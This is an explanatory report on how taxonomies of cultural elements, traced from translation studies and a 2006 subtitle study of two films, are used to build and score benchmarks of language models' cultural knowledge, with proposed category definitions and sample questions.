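# Categories of cultural elements as a basis for testing what language models know about cultures

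## What is a cultural element, and how is a model's knowledge of it tested?

A cultural element is a thing, name, practice or expression whose meaning depends on familiarity with a particular culture. Examples include the Ethiopian flatbread injera, the Mid-Autumn Festival and the Australian word "arvo". Outsiders usually need them explained. Researchers use such elements to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text. They sort the elements into a taxonomy, a set of defined categories such as food, place names, religious celebrations and dialect, and write questions for each category. One taxonomy in use has twelve categories, which two researchers drew up in 2006 for a study of film subtitles.

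The questions together form an evaluation set, or benchmark, which is a fixed collection with agreed answers or scoring rules. Each question is a test item. An item about a dish might be "Which grain do Ethiopian cooks traditionally use for injera?" (teff). An item about a festival might be "On which day of the Chinese lunar calendar does the Mid-Autumn Festival fall?" (the fifteenth of the eighth month), and one about a slang word might be "What does an Australian mean by 'arvo'?" (afternoon).

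Anyone can look those answers up, but reference books leave out much of everyday life. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition covering more than 30 language-region pairs. Its questions include what snack schoolchildren most commonly eat and what time people have dinner. For each region they added, the organisers recruited five local speakers who had spent at least half their lives there. In the multiple-choice questions, the correct answer is the one these speakers wrote most often, which is a less definite standard than the date of a festival.

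### Knowledge, values and behaviour

A model can know a fact about a culture without sharing that culture's values, and it can still behave clumsily towards someone from that culture. Researchers test knowledge, values and behaviour, often under the same name. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 378 papers on culture and language technology and finds nine separate abilities under study. One is cultural knowledge, which it illustrates with a question about which foods a kosher diet strictly prohibits. Others include agreeing with a culture's values and using language in the way a community expects.

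Tests of values usually put questions from international opinion surveys to a model and compare its answers with those of real populations. These questions have no correct answers, so the tests measure only how close a model is to each population, and the measurements are unreliable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that, across a dozen models, random variation in a model's answers was larger than the cultural signal the test was meant to measure in 49 of 117 pairings of a model with a question. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model about as far as the distance between actual countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by their survey answers.

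*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model knows about a culture from how it behaves, using three levels: awareness, sensitivity and competence. In one example, a user from Japan wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A model with awareness has the facts right, for instance that Japanese workplaces value formality. A model with sensitivity also frames them respectfully and does not present them as a rule for every office and generation. Competence shows only over several turns, when the user adds something about the situation and the model adjusts. According to the paper, most existing evaluation sets test only awareness.

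A model's behaviour can also change with the cultural setting, and factual questions would not reveal this. *CuBEs* (2026) describes tests that score how strongly a given behaviour appears in a model's output, with and without a cultural setting. In one case, the average score was 8.78 with no culture mentioned and 2.72 across twelve cultures, enough to change the verdict from "strongly present" to "absent".

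Categories such as food, place names and dialect belong in tests of knowledge because they list things a person could know about. A good score on them is evidence of awareness in Nejadgholi and colleagues' sense, but little evidence of the other two levels. Knowledge is still worth testing separately. In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it necessary but not sufficient, because a model needs the facts to reliably interpret a reference to a local custom but may still apply them badly. *CulturALL* (2026) similarly distinguishes storing cultural knowledge from applying it in real situations.

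### What a correct answer shows in each format

In a multiple-choice item with four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. How much a correct answer shows about the model's knowledge depends heavily on how plausible the wrong options are. If a question about a Nigerian soup has three Italian options out of four, the model only needs to recognise which name looks Nigerian. In the competition that Ousidhoum and colleagues describe, each of the four options represents a different country or region, so a name that sounds local could give the answer away there too. The reviewing rules for *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a set of questions on African cultures, require every option to seem possible to someone unfamiliar with the culture. They also require the options to match in length and grammar, and they forbid "none of the above".

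Such rules matter because models can exploit the options themselves. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answering questions about videos kept roughly half of their accuracy when the video was removed. Some of that accuracy comes from guessing, and the experiment did not concern culture, so the figure does not apply to cultural tests. Those tests still share the weakness, because any list of options gives a model something to use besides knowledge.

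A short-answer item has no list of options, so the model has to produce "teff" unaided, and a correct answer is stronger evidence. In the competition that Ousidhoum and colleagues ran, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that served as a baseline, averaged 92.69% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers. Those averages cover different sets of regions, and the second mixes questions in English with questions in local languages. A fairer comparison uses only the questions about Morocco asked in English, on which the same model scored 84.90% on multiple choice and 43.4% on short answers.

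Part of such a gap comes from the marking. The organisers compared each short answer with the accepted answers word for word, after standardising accents and, for some languages, grammatical endings. They gave no credit for answers that were only close in meaning, because a croissant for breakfast is not cake or bread. But this meant that correct answers in an unexpected form also counted as wrong. One competing team had people re-mark its Persian answers, and the human marks were 18 percentage points higher than the automatic ones. A low score on short answers can therefore reflect rigid marking as well as gaps in the model's knowledge, and this risk is greatest in languages whose words change form a great deal.

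In the third format, the model writes its answer freely, and people or another model mark it. Chen and colleagues used a model to mark answers to 1,064 questions in 11 languages, which native speakers wrote from local sources. The marking model checks whether the response contains the reference answer and accepts spelling variants and other names for the same thing. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro did best of the 21 models tested, answering 67.9% of the questions correctly. It was also the marking model, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

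Free answers bring in another possibility: the model can decline to commit itself. Chen and colleagues therefore compute two shares, the correct answers among all questions (CO) and the correct answers among those the model attempted (CGA), and rank models by the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 × CO × CGA / (CO + CGA)

The ranking of models depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude-Opus-4.7 gave no committed answer to 38.8% of the questions. It was right on 39.5% of all questions (CO) but on 64.5% of those it attempted (CGA), for an F of 49.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got more of all questions right, 44.5%, but rarely held back from answering, so its F was lower, at 45.4. CO is the better measure of how much a model knows, while CGA is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer it has given.

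Human markers can judge things that a comparison with a reference answer misses, such as whether an explanation of a custom makes sense, but they are slow and expensive. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) describes a set of 296 questions, each used in both multiple-choice and open form, and people scored open answers to only 59 of them. Even good marking usually compares an open answer with a meaning that the test makers fixed beforehand. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, object that this leaves out interpretation, meaning whether a model can explain how a reference works in a particular text, support its reading with evidence, and revise it after criticism.

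### Why the tests need categories

A spelling test can draw words at random from a dictionary, but there is no comparable list of everything in Moroccan culture, and nobody could say when such a list was complete. Each person also belongs to several cultures at once, such as those of their region, religion, profession and class, and which of them matters depends on the situation. Test makers therefore pick something concrete and countable as a proxy, or stand-in, for the rest.

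The fullest account of this practice comes from Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*. They searched the main archives of language-technology research and labelled by hand more than 90 papers on culture and language models from 2020 to 2024. They had meant to record how each paper defined culture, but none contained an explicit definition beyond broad phrases such as "the way of life" of a group. They therefore examined the papers' data, reasoning that a researcher who builds a test about food has in effect decided that food will represent culture.

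They found two sorts of proxy. A demographic proxy defines the group whose culture is being tested, by region, language, religion, ethnicity, gender, race or level of education. A semantic proxy defines the part of the culture being tested, such as food and drink, names, or emotions and values. Every study involves both, whether or not its makers say so. For example, a set of questions about Indonesian festivals uses a country as its demographic proxy and festivals as its semantic proxy. The categories this report follows, from place names to dialect, are semantic proxies. *Back to the Communities* (2025), which deals with image generators, further divides semantic proxies into material things such as clothing and non-material ones such as traditions.

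Region and language were the most common demographic proxies. Adilazuarda and colleagues count 37 of 90 papers for region, 35 for language and 17 for both. Their wording makes it unclear whether the first two figures include the 17. If they do, 55 of the 90 papers used at least one of the two proxies; if not, 89 did. Caste, which matters a great deal in India, hardly appeared. Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to the choice of groups, which followed Western debates about diversity and inclusion.

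Papers with a semantic proxy covered an even narrower range, with 25 of the 55 dealing with emotions and values. This is partly because international surveys offer ready-made questions and answers from many countries. A typical question is whether people in a named country think it justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled. This is a knowledge question about values, which shows how easily the two kinds of test can be confused.

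Adilazuarda and colleagues used a list of 21 areas of meaning from earlier work on how vocabulary differs between languages. They found no studies on several of them, including time, quantity, kinship, spatial relations and the body. The list did not include names of people and places, so they added names as a further proxy. A test that treats place names and personal names as separate categories therefore includes categories that one of the field's main reference lists omits.

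These figures describe the field in 2024, and it has grown quickly since. A newer count by Chakraborty and colleagues covers papers up to the end of 2025. In it, 72.8% of papers use language as the main proxy for culture, 22.2% use a country or region, and 5% use anything else. The figure for language is not evidence of a sharp rise in its use, because Chakraborty and colleagues assigned each paper to a single proxy and kept only papers that contributed a new dataset or method. In both counts, language and region are much more common than any other proxy. The newer survey also found more than 100 datasets on cultural knowledge, so tests of the kind described here are no longer scarce. It did not repeat the count by semantic proxy, so the 2024 list of neglected areas has no direct update.

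A total score hides these choices. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that an evaluation set may look cross-cultural while testing "only one thin slice of culture", such as trivia or a values questionnaire. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) adds that overall accuracy does not separate a lack of cultural knowledge from a lack of general knowledge. Adilazuarda and colleagues ask researchers to state which proxies their data represent. A written list of categories is one way to do this, because it shows readers which parts of a culture the questions cover and which they leave out.

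## Where does the list of twelve categories come from?

The list of twelve categories comes from translation studies, where scholars have been sorting cultural elements since the 1940s. A dish, a school exam or a unit of land may have no counterpart in the language a translator is writing in. Elements that cause this difficulty in a text are called culture-specific items. Several scholars have categorized these items, each with a different practical problem in mind, and that problem usually explains what their list contains.

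### Earlier lists

The American linguist Eugene Nida worked with Bible translators. His article "Linguistics and Ethnology in Translation-Problems" (*Word*, 1945) discusses the difficulty of translating between peoples who live in different surroundings. According to Nida, Maya farmers could not conceive of land without vegetation unless someone had cleared it to grow maize, so he advised translators to render the desert of Palestine as an "abandoned place".

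Advice like this depends on knowing how the readers live, and Nida divided the likely sources of trouble into five domains. The American Translators Association's *Analyzing the Message*, which follows a book he published in 1975, lists them as ecology, material culture, social culture, religious culture and linguistic culture. Under material culture, for example, it warns that some patients may use a soup spoon when a doctor tells them to take a tablespoon of medicine. Linguistic culture includes the language itself, even its syntax and capital letters. Later scholars disagreed about whether language belongs on such a list.

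The Bulgarian translators Sergei Vlahov and Sider Florin worked on a narrower problem. From 1970 onwards, they wrote about words that have no equivalent in another language because its speakers do not have the thing the word names. They called these words realia and sorted them into three groups. Geographical realia include words for landforms, such as "steppe" and "fjord". Ethnographic realia cover daily life, work, art, measures and money. Social and political realia include words for administrative districts, public offices and military ranks. Vlahov and Florin treated proper names as a separate problem.

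Peter Newmark, a British scholar, wrote for students. Munday (2016), in *Equivalence and Equivalent Effect*, counts him among those whom Nida influenced and notes how widely translator training courses have used his books. In *A Textbook of Translation* (1988), Newmark adapted Nida's domains into five categories that a trainee could apply to a text:

- ecology, such as plants, winds and landscapes
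- material culture, meaning food, clothes, houses, towns and transport
- social culture, meaning work and leisure
- organisations, customs and ideas, whether political, religious or artistic
- gestures and habits

He left language out, arguing that translation would be impossible if language were part of culture. An evaluation set called XCR-Bench has since used his categories to test language models.

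All these lists depend on someone being able to recognise a cultural item on sight. *Specific cultural items and their translation* (Franco Aixelá, 1995) describes such items as among the most troublesome problems in translation, and in a chapter published the next year Franco Aixelá explained why they are also hard to define. Everything in a language is a product of culture, so a definition based on where a word comes from would include every word. He instead proposed that an item is culture-specific if it causes a problem in a particular translation, because the readers lack the thing or because it has a different standing in their culture. On this definition, injera is a culture-specific item when an Amharic novel is translated into Norwegian, but probably not when it is translated into Tigrinya, whose speakers also eat it. Because so much depends on the pair of cultures, Franco Aixelá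 needed only two broad categories, proper names and common expressions. He put more work into classifying what translators do with the items, from keeping them to replacing them.

Jan Pedersen, who studied television subtitles in Scandinavia, wanted to describe how subtitlers handle such items and why they choose one solution over another. He covered only what he called extralinguistic cultural references, which point to something outside the language. *Anglophone culture through the Western Balkan lens* (Božović, 2021) applies Pedersen's framework to Montenegrin subtitles. The references include names of people, places and institutions, events, historical and fictional characters, works of art, folklore, religion, customs and entertainment, but not idioms, slang, dialect or proverbs. Pedersen also separated references that both audiences know, such as the FBI and Coca-Cola, from those that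 only the original audience knows, such as Walmart in the Montenegrin case. Božović acknowledges that researchers often make that judgement by intuition. Pedersen's main book came out in 2011, too late to have influenced the twelve categories.

### The study of two films

The categories first appear in Espindola's Brazilian master's thesis, *The Use and Abuse of Subtitling as a Practice of Cultural Representation* (2005). Test makers cite *Two facets in the subtitling process* (2006), an article she wrote with her supervisor, Vasconcellos.

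Espindola and Vasconcellos were interested in political power. English-speaking countries export films for others to subtitle, while countries such as Brazil mostly do the subtitling. The two researchers expected this imbalance to show in the subtitles, and they described it with two terms from the translation theorist Lawrence Venuti. A subtitle foreignises an item if it leaves the foreign element visible, and domesticates it if it substitutes something familiar to the new audience. They also counted omissions as domestication.

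They compared the subtitles of two films, one for each direction of translation. *City of God* is a Brazilian film about drug gangs in a housing project in Rio de Janeiro, with English subtitles. *Boyz n the Hood* is an American film about young Black men in South Los Angeles, with subtitles in Brazilian Portuguese. Both are dramas about poor neighbourhoods, and both sets of subtitles were made for home video.

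They first transcribed or downloaded the spoken dialogue and the subtitles and compared them line by line. They picked out the culture-specific items, which they call culture-bound terms, sorted them into the twelve categories and set them out in tables. For each item, they asked whether a lack of space on the screen could explain a change or an omission, then judged whether the subtitle domesticated or foreignised the item. Finally, they assessed how far domestication and foreignisation explained the overall pattern. According to the thesis, Espindola chose terms that were hard to translate, meaning that she could not find them in dictionaries or on the web, and counted repeated terms once.

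The table gives the categories in their original order, with the number of items in each film and how many of them the subtitles foreignised.

| Category | *City of God*: items | Foreignised | *Boyz n the Hood*: items | Foreignised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toponyms | 11 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Anthroponyms | 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Forms of entertainment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Means of transportation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
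| Fictional characters | 0 | – | 4 | 3 |
| Legal system | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Local institutions | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Measuring system | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Food and drink | 0 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Scholastic references | 0 | – | 3 | 0 |
| Religious celebrations | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Dialect | 6 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 30 | 1 | 29 | 18 |

(The article gives the total for *Boyz n the Hood* as 27, but its own categories add up to 29.)

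The English subtitles domesticated 29 of 30 Brazilian items, while the Portuguese ones foreignised 18 of 29 American items. In the English subtitles, a man who died in a cell on Ilha Grande, an island with a prison, "died in a jail". The Rio district of Madureira became "the neighborhood", and the singer Raul Seixas became "rock". The one item kept was Barra, a district that a lost driver is looking for, and it was misspelt as "Bara". The Portuguese subtitles kept Crenshaw, Kunta Kinte and a football player's 276 yards without explanation.

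Espindola and Vasconcellos attribute the difference to the unequal power of the two cultures. Lack of space does not explain all of it, since they found that the subtitles left out Ilha Grande and the football club Flamengo even where there was room on the screen. But they studied only one film in each direction, so the difference could also come from the habits of a particular subtitler or company. The thesis describes how video distributors impose rules on subtitlers and how revisers change their work.

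Familiarity could also explain these choices. Many Brazilians knew the Hulk and few Americans had heard of Madureira, so subtitlers who wanted only to be understood might have chosen the same way. Božović's figures are some evidence against this. In 110 episodes of three English-language series, he found 549 cultural references that he judged unfamiliar to viewers in Montenegro. The subtitlers kept 53.8% of them, usually with the spelling adapted. Subtitlers working from English into a smaller language may therefore keep foreign references even when viewers are unlikely to know them. His study did not cover subtitles into English, where the Brazilian result is most striking.

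Espindola and Vasconcellos cite Newmark and Franco Aixelá, but say they devised the categories for their own study. They took most of the definitions from websites and an English dictionary, and the one for dialect from the linguist Michael Halliday. They do not claim that the list covers a whole culture, and they report no check on whether a second person would sort the items in the same way. They may have given the list so little support because their argument about power rests on the choice between domesticating and foreignising, and the categories mainly serve to arrange the evidence.

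The list also fits these two films closely. Neither film has items in all twelve categories, but together they cover them all, and two categories have only one item each. "Religious celebrations" exists because a character in *Boyz n the Hood* mentions Thanksgiving. "Legal system" covers one item from *City of God*, and in the thesis it was still called "Brazilian Legal System". Clothing, housing, plants and gestures are all in Newmark's scheme but have no category of their own in this list.

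The dialect row suggests that the sorting also depended on who did it. *City of God* has six items under dialect and *Boyz n the Hood* has none, although the American film is full of African American English. The article quotes the line "Who he think you is?", but as an example of a fictional character's name. Two Brazilian researchers may have noticed dialect more readily in their own language.

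### How the list changed

One of the list's makers was involved in its first revision. In *Domestication and Foreignization* (2011), Matielo and Espindola applied the list to an episode of the American television series *Heroes*. They compared the official Brazilian subtitles with a set made by fans, expecting the fans to make different choices because they had no company rules to follow. They used ten of the categories, leaving out legal system and dialect without giving a reason. Without dialect, the list came close to Pedersen's restriction to things outside the language.

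The expected difference did not appear. Of 42 items, the official subtitles foreignised 32 and the fans' subtitles 31. Three categories (transport, measuring systems and religious celebrations) were empty, while 25 of the 42 items were personal names, most of them belonging to the show's own characters, such as Claire and Micah. A Brazilian viewer needs no knowledge of the United States to follow who Claire is, and subtitlers rarely translate a name like hers. Since personal names make up 22 of the 32 items that the official subtitles foreignised, the total is weak evidence of how the subtitlers treated American culture. Pedersen's framework avoids this problem by separating references to the real world from those that exist only inside the story.

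The list was first used to test language models in LatamQA, a set of more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about 20 Latin American countries. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) adopts ten of the 2006 categories by name. It restores legal system and dialect and leaves out transport and measuring systems, again without giving a reason. Only eight of the original categories appear in all three versions: toponyms, anthroponyms, entertainment, fictional characters, institutions, food and drink, scholastic references and religious celebrations.

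Karmim and colleagues also widened several definitions. Entertainment now includes artistic expression, institutions include national symbols, and dialect includes slang. Some other categories came to cover more in practice. Two people created the category "fictional characters" for a film that mentions the Hulk and Freddy Krueger, and in LatamQA the same category includes a question about the Bacab, a figure from Maya religion who protects bees.

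LatamQA is unusual in taking its categories from the 2006 article. Other projects use closely related lists. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, an audit of stories and news reports written by models, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort cultural markers into ten categories that they credit to other work. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) describes a test of machine translation with five categories: material, social, linguistic, religious and ecological culture. These are Nida's five domains, applied to Chinese expressions such as "Grain Rain", a period in the traditional calendar. Because the models in that test translate texts, the categories serve much the same purpose as they did for Nida.

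### What changes when the list becomes a test

A film determines which cultural elements its subtitler has to deal with, such as a character's mention of Madureira. Someone writing questions about toponyms in Rio de Janeiro has to choose which places to ask about, and far more outsiders know Copacabana or Sugarloaf Mountain than Madureira. A model's score for toponyms will depend heavily on that choice, and the category includes no criteria for making it.

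The number of items in a category also means something different in a test. The researchers found no food or drink item in *City of God* that met their rule, which is a finding about the film's dialogue. In a test, an empty category would mean that nobody wrote the questions. Test makers also have to decide, without guidance from the list, how much each category should count. Names of people and places made up 18 of the 30 items in *City of God*, 10 of the 29 in *Boyz n the Hood* and 32 of the 42 in *Heroes*. A test in the same proportions would consist largely of names, whereas one with equal numbers in each category would give measuring systems as much weight as places.

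Karmim and colleagues partly avoid these decisions by starting from existing texts, as a subtitler does. They collected Wikipedia articles filed under headings such as "Cultura de Chile". They labelled 500 by hand, rejecting those that contained none of the cultural elements on the list, and trained a classifier on these labels to filter the rest. Another language model then assigned each type of subject to a category, and people quickly checked the results. The selection was therefore limited to what Wikipedia's editors had chosen to cover. The balance between categories also follows Wikipedia, with food and drink taking up a larger share of the articles about Spain than of those about Latin America.

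Another change is that a test question usually names one culture and leaves the outsider undefined, whereas for Franco Aixelá an item is culture-specific only in relation to the readers of a particular translation. The FBI is an American institution and would fit the list, but a question about it would reveal little about a model's knowledge of the United States, because people almost everywhere have heard of it. To find elements that separate familiarity with a culture from general knowledge, test makers need something like Pedersen's distinction between references known to both audiences and references known to only one. The twelve categories do not include this distinction.

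Espindola looked for terms that she could not find in dictionaries or on the web, because those gave subtitlers trouble. Tests of language models nearly reverse this rule, since they need answers that people can agree on, which favours elements that someone has already documented. One LatamQA question under dialect asks which social group Chileans disparage with the word "flaite", and the answer comes from a Wikipedia article. The training text of language models commonly includes Wikipedia, so a category that once held speech too local for reference books can now consist of expressions probably described in a model's training text.

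## What belongs in each category, and where do the categories overlap?

Espindola and Vasconcellos gave each of their twelve categories a short definition, which they needed only for sorting items from the films into tables. Test makers also have to decide whether an item is cultural at all, and a dictionary definition of food or transport does not help with that.

The audit by Feng and colleagues accepts a marker only if it is a "non-generic, culturally specific entity, practice, or concept". But the accepted markers include "church" and "dragon", so the wording alone does not keep out general things.

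Two conditions are easier to apply to a test question. First, the answer should change if the question names a different culture. "Is murder a crime in Brazil?" fails, because the answer is yes everywhere. Second, the answer should depend on what people in the culture do, say or associate with something. "On which ocean does Rio de Janeiro lie?" fails, because anyone with a map can answer it. A question about the Hulk's colour also fails, because his films have reached audiences almost everywhere.

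Some questions are borderline tests of what a model knows about a culture. *CultureScope* (2025), a framework for testing models on cultural topics, records that the legal drinking age in Spain is 18. Many countries set the same age, so a model could guess the answer without knowing Spanish law.

The table applies both conditions to the twelve categories and to slang, which the 2006 list does not mention. The questions in the last column look cultural but fail at least one condition.

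| Category | Definition for testing | Good test item | Looks cultural but is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toponyms | A place name that people in the culture associate with more than a location | In the Rio of the 1960s, where was a robber who had ended up on Ilha Grande? (In prison) | On which ocean does Rio de Janeiro lie? |
| Anthroponyms | A real person's name or nickname, or a naming custom, with associations that insiders know | An American compares a friend's father to "Malcolm Farrakhan". Which two men does the name combine? (Malcolm X and Louis Farrakhan) | In which year was Malcolm X born? |
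| Forms of entertainment | A game, sport, performance or pastime, excluding meals and festivals | Which two clubs play in a "Fla-Flu"? (Flamengo and Fluminense) | How many players does a Brazilian football team field? |
| Means of transportation | A vehicle, service or travel custom particular to the culture | What was a Corcel in the Brazil of the 1970s? (A Ford car) | What must a passenger buy to ride the São Paulo metro? |
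| Fictional characters | An invented or legendary figure whom people mention without explanation | Which figure do Brazilian children imitate when they race on one leg? (The Saci) | What colour is the Hulk? |
| Legal system | A law, right or procedure of a particular jurisdiction | A Brazilian loses his job "without FGTS". What does he miss out on? (Money from a fund that employers pay into) | Is murder a crime in Brazil? |
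| Local institutions | A public body, company or association, considered for its role in local life | Where do Brazilians take a signature for official recognition? (A *cartório*) | What do doctors at a hospital in Recife do? |
| Measuring system | A unit or scale in customary use | In which unit do Taiwanese estate agents usually give the size of a flat? (The ping) | How many centimetres make a metre in Taiwan? |
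| Food and drink | A dish, ingredient or drink characteristic of the culture, or a way of preparing or serving it | What do Brazilian cooks wrap *pamonha* in? (Corn husks) | Which nutrient do Brazilians mainly get from rice? |
| Scholastic references | An exam, grade, qualification or school custom | Is a grade average of 2.3 strong or weak for a selective American university? (Weak) | Which theorem gives Brazilian pupils the longest side of a right-angled triangle? |
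| Religious celebrations | An event that marks a religious occasion | According to the story behind Brazil's June bonfires, whose birth did the first fire announce? (John the Baptist's) | On what date do Brazilian Catholics celebrate Christmas? |
| Dialect | A word, pronunciation or grammatical form that marks a speaker's region or social group | Is a Spanish speaker who calls an avocado "palta" more likely to be Chilean or Mexican? (Chilean) | What does "casa" mean in Chile? |
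| Slang | An informal word or meaning that a group uses in place of a neutral one | In *City of God*, a robber "didn't pay the *samangos*". Whom did he not pay? (The police) | What does a teenager in Rio mean by "OK"? |

### Names of places, people and characters

In the 2006 definitions, a toponym is the name of any locality, region or feature of the earth's surface. Anthroponyms are the names and nicknames of ordinary and famous people, and names for someone's regional background. A fictional character is a person in a novel, play or film. These definitions identify kinds of name but do not specify what someone familiar with the culture should know about a name. The definitions for testing therefore require an association, such as the one between Ilha Grande and prison.

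The boundaries between the three are also not always clear. Three of the seven entries for personal names in *City of God* contain "paulista", a word for anyone from the state of São Paulo. Kunta Kinte is also under personal names, although he is the hero of Alex Haley's novel *Roots*. Haley presented him as one of his own ancestors, so either category could fit. The names of two Los Angeles gangs, "Crenshaw Mafia" and "Rollin' Sixties", are under toponyms. "Washington" is under local institutions, because the speaker means a school.

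Annotators who label names in texts have rules for such cases. *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (Amalyy and Labatut, 2024) sets out rules for novels. Words for the inhabitants of a place go into a separate category for groups. If one name contains another, annotators normally label the longer one, so "Crenshaw Mafia" would not be a place. If a name could refer to a place or an organisation, annotators decide from the context. Hogwarts, for example, is an institution, but it counts as a place when Harry Potter takes the train there. If the context doesn't settle it, they choose the organisation. Amalyy and Labatut admit that they sometimes give up accuracy to keep the rules simple enough to follow.

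### Law, institutions, schools, transport and measures

The 2006 definition of a legal system is the least usable of the twelve. It refers to "rules of conduct inherent in human nature" that bind human society. This is natural law, the idea that some rules hold everywhere, whatever a parliament decides. Taken literally, the definition excludes local law, including the category's only item, FGTS. FGTS is a fund that Brazilian law requires employers to pay into for their workers. A question about law needs to name a jurisdiction, and a date if the law might change.

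A local institution, in the 2006 wording, is an organisation that serves people in an area such as health, education, work or religion. A scholastic reference is anything related to school or studying. A school fits both categories, and Espindola and Vasconcellos list Banning, a Los Angeles high school, in both tables. They also enter one line under both personal names and institutions, because it mentions "Mister G.Q." and the Fox Hills Mall. These two double entries explain the mismatch in the article's total for *Boyz n the Hood*. The simplest fix is to treat schools as institutions and keep scholastic references for exams, grades and customs.

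The definitions of transport (facilities for moving people and goods) and measuring systems (units of size, weight, speed and length) do mention that these can differ between cultures, but neither makes clear where its category ends. *CultureScope* groups calendars and payment systems with measurement, and puts driving rules, which are also law, under transport. Under the narrower definitions in the table, measuring systems exclude calendars and money, and driving rules belong to the legal system.

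### Food and entertainment

In the 2006 categories, food and drink meant any solid or liquid that people use as nourishment. This includes both tap water and feijoada, a Brazilian stew of beans and pork, so the definition does not separate culturally specific items from others. Entertainment covered amusements, shows, and hospitality such as dinners, parties and business lunches, so a dinner belonged to both categories.

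Excluding meals from the entertainment category settles where dinners belong, but some customs still combine food and leisure. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026), which classifies the reasons expressions are hard to translate, gives the Spanish word "sobremesa" as an example. It means the time people spend chatting after a meal, though in Brazil the same word means dessert. A question about the Spanish word could test knowledge of eating habits, leisure or Spanish vocabulary.

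It helps to assign categories to questions rather than to the things they mention, because the same thing can fit several categories. *CultureScope* files its information about alcohol in Spain under several headings, including legal norms, drinking habits and regional drinks. A question about wine would be labeled as drink if it concerns what Spaniards have with lunch, and as law if it concerns the drinking age.

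This rule still requires a decision when a question's subject and answer belong to different categories. *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) contains 21,853 questions about India, some of them drawn from a text about dance and music in the state of Chhattisgarh. The answer to one is the harvest season, which people associate with the Saila dance, and the answer to another is a marriage rite. Classifying by subject puts both questions under dance, while classifying by answer puts the second under ritual. Either convention works as long as everyone writing questions uses the same one.

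### Celebrations and everyday religion

The 2006 list defines a religious celebration as doing something special to mark a religious occasion. Its only example is Thanksgiving, which many Americans celebrate without religious observance. Read strictly, the definition excludes secular festivals. *GIMMICK* (2025), an evaluation set that includes questions about images, has a question about the title of the woman wearing a sash (Cherry Queen) at the cherry festival in Sefrou, Morocco. The accompanying description mentions a parade, bands, floats and sports clubs, but nothing religious.

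The list also lacks a category for everyday religious observance, such as prayer, dietary rules or a shrine at home. Two lines from *City of God* involve such observance, but both are categorized as dialect. One mentions *macumba*, a popular name for Afro-Brazilian religious practices, and the other comes from a ritual scene.

Other lists separate rituals from religion. Feng and colleagues put Christmas and the Moon Festival under rituals, and churches and temples under religion. Maji and colleagues have separate categories for rituals and ceremonies, festivals, and religion. The religious type in *Translating the Untranslatable* is broader, since it covers any language with religious or philosophical significance.

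The simplest way to separate celebrations from everyday observance in a test is by whether the question concerns a special occasion or a routine. A question about the June bonfires belongs under celebrations. A question about why many followers of Candomblé, an Afro-Brazilian religion, wear white on Fridays (to honour the deity Oxalá) belongs under everyday observance.

### Dialect, slang and idiom

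The 2006 definition describes dialect as variation that depends on the user and indicates the speaker's class, age, sex or education. It does not mention region, which most people think of first. Dialect in this sense includes pronunciation and grammar as well as words. Slang consists only of informal vocabulary, so a speaker may drop it in a job interview and still have a recognisable dialect. An idiom is a fixed expression whose meaning does not follow from its words, and it does not have to be regional or informal.

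The six dialect items from *City of God* mix slang, such as "a pampa" (plenty), with non-standard pronunciation, such as "tóchico" for a word meaning drugs, and old or rural forms, such as "suncê" for "you". A real idiom is listed under personal names. A character thinks that a man from São Paulo "vai dançar", literally "is going to dance", meaning he will come to grief. The line is presumably there because it contains "paulista". Feng and colleagues leave a similar gap. They told the people checking their markers that idioms and slang count, but none of their ten categories is for language.

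Words for food show why dialect needs its own rule. *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025) lists Spanish words that come from Quechua, an Andean language family. It puts "papa" (potato) under food, but notes that the word can also mean a lie in Mexico and an easy task in Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay. It also puts "palta", the word for avocado in Argentina, Chile, Peru and Uruguay, under food.

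Replacing a regional word with a neutral one usually shows whether a question is about dialect or about the thing the word names. "What do Peruvians eat with palta?" works as well with "avocado", so it is about food, while "Who says palta?" makes no sense after the change, so it is about dialect. If speakers would avoid the word on formal occasions, the question is about slang.

### Festa Junina under three labelling rules

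Even with better definitions, some elements belong in several categories. Festa Junina, for example, is a series of festivities held throughout Brazil in June around the feast days of Saint Anthony, Saint John and Saint Peter. People light bonfires, eat corn dishes and dance the *quadrilha*. In the Northeast, they celebrate to *forró* music, as Souza, Andrade and colleagues describe in *Anarriê, Alavantu*.

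The *quadrilha* itself has several parts. The University of São Paulo (USP) glossary entry "Quadrilha" traces the dance to the French quadrille, which began in aristocratic ballrooms. The dancers wear old-fashioned rural clothes, the setting is a country wedding, and a caller directs the steps. Some of the calls are altered French. According to the Federal University of Sergipe (UFS), "anarriê" comes from *en arrière* and sends the couples backwards, while "changê" is the call to change partners.

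Food can overlap with regional speech, as *canjica* shows. In Brazil's Northeast, *canjica* is usually a smooth pudding of fresh corn, which people in São Paulo call *curau*. In São Paulo, *canjica* is a sweet dish of white corn kernels, which Northeasterners call *mugunzá*. A question such as "What is canjica made from?" has no single correct answer unless it names a region.

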